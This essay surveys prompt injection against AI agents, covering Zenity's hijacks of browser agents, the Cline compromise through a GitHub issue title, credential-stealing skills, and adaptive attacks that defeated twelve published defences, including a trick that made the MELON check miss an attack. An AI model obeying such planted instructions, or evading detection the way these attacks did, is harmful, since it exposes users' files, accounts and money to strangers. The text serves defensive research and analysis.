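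The companies responded differently. Besides blocking access to local files, Perplexity required more confirmations for sensitive actions and let administrators disable the agent on chosen sites, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. 1Password said the root cause was in Perplexity's browser, but added an option to require confirmation before it fills in a password. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports on Claude as "informative", a label bug programmes commonly use for reports that need no immediate fix. OpenAI acknowledged the report on Atlas, which it was due to close on 9 August. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had patched the problems by August. CTech reported that some of the five companies called the behaviour intended, but did not name them.

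The hard boundaries had mixed results. After Perplexity corrected its file block, Zenity got past it a second time. Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their agents away from services running on the user's own computer, and Zenity quickly got around those blocks too. Atlas did better. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* called it the most hardened browser the team had tested, and none of the attacks Zenity described on Atlas reached local files or services, which OpenAI had put off limits.

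Atlas's limit on shopping was less successful. OpenAI had prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button, but the hijacked agent filled the basket, changed the delivery address and then asked Amazon's own AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order. The block on the button worked as designed but didn't cover this other way of ordering. A developer who sets a hard boundary has to consider every route to the harmful result, including routes through other companies' agents.

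These limits were still useful. In the summary of a 2026 conference talk, Bargury said that some browser makers had "meaningfully made our lives as hackers difficult" by using fixed filters and human reviews.

### The Cline compromise and other real attacks

Unlike the PleaseFix demonstrations, the compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, affected real users. Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could file a report, and its title went straight into Claude's prompt.

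Bargury investigated the case for his newsletter in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (mbgsec, 2026). The researcher Adnan Khan had found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up several times but got no answer. In late January someone else opened a GitHub issue whose title told Claude to install software. That software led, through several more conventional steps, to the theft of the credentials that Cline's developers used to publish new versions. On 17 February the attacker published an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. It stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

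The attacker could have done far worse, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of Cline was unchanged. Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The incident is good evidence that a planted sentence can start a serious break-in, but weaker evidence that criminals were already relying on the method.

It also bears on the argument about disclosure. Khan's private reports achieved nothing for more than five weeks, while Cline's developers fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after he published it. But Bargury found that the attacker had copied the method from tests Khan had left in a public project, so early publicity helped the attacker before it helped users. The flaw was also architectural, the kind Bargury thinks researchers should report to the developer.

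A later case looks more clearly criminal. Zenity (2026) described attackers who copied popular "skills", which are add-on instructions that teach an agent to do a task. They let the copies build up a clean record, then added instructions to search for passwords and keys on programmers' machines. This family of skills was installed well over a million times in total before GitHub and Vercel, which ran the registry, removed the listings. The total does not measure how many people lost anything.

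Bargury and Sharbat responded with another idea from malware defence. Analysts have long opened suspicious files on an isolated computer to see what they do. Zenity's free service, AI Total, runs a skill in a similar environment, with realistic bait, and records its behaviour. This avoids judging a skill by its wording. But a skill that behaves well at first can change later, as these did, so one test is not enough.

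### His advice

Bargury's advice starts from the assumption that an injection will eventually work. In 2024 he compared AI applications to experimental drugs. There may be good reasons to take one, but the person taking it should assess the risk and not leave that to the manufacturer. His suggestions for developers included the following:

- Do not display links or images from the model's answers, or else restrict which addresses they can point to.
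- Ask for the user's consent before sensitive actions.
- Do not build one person's login into a plugin that other people can use.
- Let security teams see what the agent does.

He presented these measures as ways to limit the damage, at some cost in usefulness.

His colleague Cohen similarly advised users of browser agents, in Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026), to assume that someone will hijack the agent and to take away everything it does not need. Notebookcheck suggested keeping the agent logged out of important accounts, such as the user's main mailbox. This is probably the most reliable advice, since an attacker cannot misuse access that the agent lacks. It is also the most inconvenient to follow, because many people want a browser agent precisely to deal with their email.

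Approval is less reliable, since Zenity's attack on Claude worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Part of the attack used code that looked harmless but loaded something else, and a user who sees only the harmless part may well approve it. A request for approval is more useful if it shows the actual effect, such as "share this folder with an address outside the company".

Monitoring is the advice closest to Bargury's business. Zenity's software finds a company's agents, checks how they are set up, watches what they do and blocks suspicious actions. In January 2026 he wrote in mbgsec that he had spent a year asking people whether they would know if someone targeted their AI systems, and that answers varied. The question is fair, though it could also help Zenity sell its software. Companies need some record of what their agents do, if only to investigate afterwards. But an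 alert cannot recover a file that an agent has already sent out, so a company that buys monitoring still has to decide what its agents should be able to access.

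## Where other researchers and AI companies agree and disagree

Many others agree with Bargury that prompt injection is unlikely to be completely fixed. They disagree mostly about what developers should do in the meantime, although one recent paper also questions his explanation of the cause.

### Others who expect no complete fix

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, also starts from the model's inability to distinguish a stranger's text from its developer's instructions, so he focuses on what an agent can do. His "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal data, and removing any one prevents the theft.

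The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that advises on computer security, took a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that a database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. In his view, training a model to favour instructions over data imposes a distinction that the technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model, and that it may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

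This is very close to Bargury's argument, including the contrast with SQL injection and the preference for limits outside the model, and it comes from an organisation that does not sell agent security. David C is a little more cautious, saying that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. He also sees some value in measures that only make attacks harder, such as marking which text came from outside. He recommends a rule, which Willison worked out in a conversation on X, that when a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger is allowed to do. The rule is strict, since the assistant could no longer check the user's private calendar to answer a stranger who wants a meeting.

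OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its own browser two weeks later, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The outside experts in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) went further and called the risks "a feature not a bug", almost Bargury's own phrase.

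The comparison with scams implies a less strict standard than Bargury's. People still use email even though some lose money to fraudsters, and perhaps they will accept similar losses from agents. But an attack that works on one user's agent may work on every copy of the model, whereas a scam that fools one person would not fool most others.

None of these three contradicts Bargury on whether a complete fix is coming, but OpenAI disagrees with him about where to put the effort. Its main response is more training.

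### The case for training

OpenAI built an AI attacker to find injections before outsiders do. The attacker proposes a malicious text, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker then revises the text, several times if necessary. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

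One of these attacks used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outsiders because it has more computing power and can read reasoning that outsiders can't see in the product.

Bargury recalled that an OpenAI speaker who answered his question at the company's security research conference in May 2025 believed some of OpenAI's research could stop prompt injection 100% of the time. He wrote this down more than two days later, after a long journey, and warned that his summary was imperfect. He did not name the speaker. It may have been Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but this is a guess based on a photo caption in the same notes that describes Altman thinking about a question. If Bargury's recollection is right, the answer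 directly contradicts his argument and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement seven months later.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, took a position between the two when Atlas launched in October 2025. He called prompt injection an unsolved problem, but wanted users to eventually trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague. OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and set up a system to block new attacks quickly. Users could also keep the agent logged out of their accounts. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user switched to another tab.

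Bargury replied almost line by line in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He agreed with Stuckey's comparison between prompt injection and computer viruses, but thought it counted against OpenAI's plan. He compared a model trained on bad prompts to an old antivirus product with a list of known files, except that nobody can read the model's list. He called such training "mostly wasted effort", and said that an earlier OpenAI method, which taught models to rank instructions by their source, had made no difference to attackers. He also saw little value in blocking new attacks quickly, because hackers now generate working prompts automatically. Willison was a little more positive, noting that a quick response at least shortens how long a new attack works.

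Bargury was more positive about the controls for users. He liked the logged-out mode, though he doubted that people would choose it when the logged-in mode was also available. He thought Watch Mode could be a hard boundary if software always applied it on certain sites, but he asked what would happen if a hijacked AI had to switch it on. When Willison tried GitHub and a bank's website, Watch Mode did not start on either. Bargury also worried that applying it to whole websites was too broad, because people who must supervise everything soon stop paying attention.

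### How often attacks succeed

Bargury's dismissal of training is hard to reconcile with the figures Anthropic has published for its Claude models. The first four rows below come from VentureBeat's February 2026 report on the system card (a technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which covers the July 2026 system card.

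| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
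| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the setting. In the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach about 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200, so attacks on some of the targets must have almost always failed.

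Opus 5 did much better in the Gray Swan test than its predecessor. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison 2026). Even Bruce Schneier, who assumes in his promptware kill chain that injections will get through, titled a post on his blog, Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

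Even if the 129 scenarios behind Anthropic's zero success rate for attacks on browser agents were a random sample, the true rate could still be a little over 2% (at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, since real attackers look for whatever the tests left out. Zenity presented its attack on Claude in Chrome within weeks of this result. Zenity had probably developed the attack on an earlier model, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, but it is a reason to want tests by outsiders.

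Companies are also difficult to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card at the time had no equivalent breakdown by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI's account of its training does not show whether its agent is more or less robust than Anthropic's.

These results contradict Bargury's view that training is mostly wasted, but not his claim that some working prompt always remains.

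### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is the most thorough test of Bargury's claim about soft boundaries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with generic methods that ignored how the defence worked.

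In the new attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, scored how close it came to succeeding and used the score to produce better ones. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed to stop jailbreaks by the user, while the others dealt mainly with prompt injections.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Success of the adapted attacks |
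|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Spotlighting, which marks the outside text; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% for both, against as little as 1% with fixed attacks |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% with fixed attacks |
| | StruQ; Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate AI filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
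| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

MELON shows why it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the outside text. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the outside text must have caused them, so MELON flags an attack. The attack program evaded this check by adding a sentence that told the model to behave innocently whenever it was only summarising, so the second run did not repeat the suspicious tool calls.

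The human participants collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested depend on a model's behaviour, so their study strongly supports Bargury's distrust of soft boundaries. They didn't measure how often real attacks would work. They deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attackers could also see a filter's confidence score. They tested whether someone could break each defence, and left the question of what resources this would take for later research. They still recommend filters as a limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

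Their results also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's approach may help. They say the trained defences failed because they were trained against a fixed set of attacks. In image recognition, real robustness came from generating new attacks against the model as it learned, which is roughly what OpenAI's AI attacker does. But even there, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers can define a kind of image attack fairly precisely, for example as every small change to the pixels, but nobody has an equally precise definition of everything a stranger might write in an email.

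### Putting the fix in the system

Some researchers leave the model as it is and change the system around it. David C calls a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications of this kind. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models and ordinary software.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to the accounts department. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second model reads the emails and picks out the invoice, but has no tools. The ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a security policy before it lets any tool act.

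An instruction hidden in an email can still fool the second model, perhaps into choosing the wrong invoice. But it can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. If the policy also forbids sending company files to an address that came from an outsider's email, an attempt to change the recipient to such an address fails too. This guarantee holds however the attacker words the message, if the software and the policy are correct, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of what the second model reports.

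The drawback is that the agent cannot complete some tasks, or needs the user's help with them. If a user asks it to "do what my manager's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the first model cannot read. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will sometimes block what the user wanted.

CaMeL is consistent with Bargury's argument because it assumes that an attacker can fool a model and uses a hard boundary to contain the damage. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the 12 defences they tested, so their high attack success rates aren't evidence against it.

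Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler. It lists three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it handles untrusted data.
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these unless a person supervises it. Meta adapted the idea from a rule for the Chromium browser and from Willison's trifecta. Willison's third item covers only sending information out, whereas C also covers actions such as deleting files.

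Meta described a travel assistant that reads untrusted websites and can access the user's personal details. Meta therefore limits how the assistant can act and communicate externally. A person confirms each booking, and the assistant can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. A research agent that browses freely reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, so Meta limits its access to private data by running it in an isolated browser without the user's logins.

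Bargury welcomed the limits proposed in *Agents Rule of Two*. His notes on it begin with "Hard boundaries becoming popular!", and he found the name more down to earth than "lethal trifecta". He particularly liked that Meta limited which addresses the travel assistant could open instead of cutting it off from the web. He also asked whether property C includes changes to the agent's own memory, where planted instructions can persist. His main objection concerns how to apply the rule, because he thinks nobody can cleanly separate untrusted emails from private ones.

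A more serious gap in Meta's rule is that two properties can be enough to cause harm. In Bargury's 2024 bank fraud demonstration, Copilot had A and B because it read a stranger's email and had access to company files. It did not need C, because it only displayed the wrong account number and the employee made the payment. The rule would have allowed Copilot to run unsupervised. It is better at preventing damage by an agent than damage by a person the agent has misled.

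### Is separating instructions from data the right goal?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, share Bargury's pessimism for a different reason. An email asking for a travel refund might state that the head of department has approved it. Even if the email contains no hidden command, the agent has to decide whether the approval is real. If it ignores whatever an email claims, it will also reject genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian criticise system-level isolation on these grounds, citing CaMeL.

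Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the situation, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. A patient's test results can properly go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. The refund case turns on the condition, because the payment is proper only if the department head really approved it. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false approval that would make the payment proper if it were true.

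The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is genuine and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability q in both, so it lets through a share q of the attacks and refuses a share 1 − q of the genuine requests. An agent that lets through only 5% of these attacks would refuse 95% of the genuine requests.

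The proof applies only where the agent cannot verify a claim. A digital signature from the department head, or a question to the user, would distinguish the two cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but they argue, without proving it, that agents working alone will often encounter claims they cannot verify.

In their main experiment, an AI attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for a task such as a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Ordinary emails that merely claimed authority had worked less than 1% of the time. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies'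 models in 63% to 93% of cases.

This striking result supports the broader theory less well than the refund example does, because software can determine that the user never wrote the quoted message. CaMeL would also have stopped these attacks, because a plan for a summary contains no step that sends email. Separation fails the user only when the user wants the agent to act on what the email says.

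Another of their tests, which compared Meta's Llama model with a version trained to resist injections, is evidence against relying on training. When the user had not authorised any reply but an email claimed that the assistant could send one, the original model sent a reply 54% of the time and the trained version 88%. The training had apparently taught the model to resist a familiar style of attack without teaching it what the user had allowed.

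Clear instructions did help in a test without an attacker. A colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the company, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped entirely, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. A soft boundary can evidently prevent many mistakes, even if a determined attacker could get past it.

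The refund argument doesn't refute Bargury's conclusion, but it changes his second premise, that instructions and data arrive in a single stream. If Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right, a model that could separate the two perfectly would still have to decide which data to believe, so the mixed stream is only part of the problem. Bargury's contrast with SQL injection also looks less complete, because a database can safely treat a visitor's text as only a value to look up, but an assistant that handles refunds has to let an email's contents influence whether it pays.
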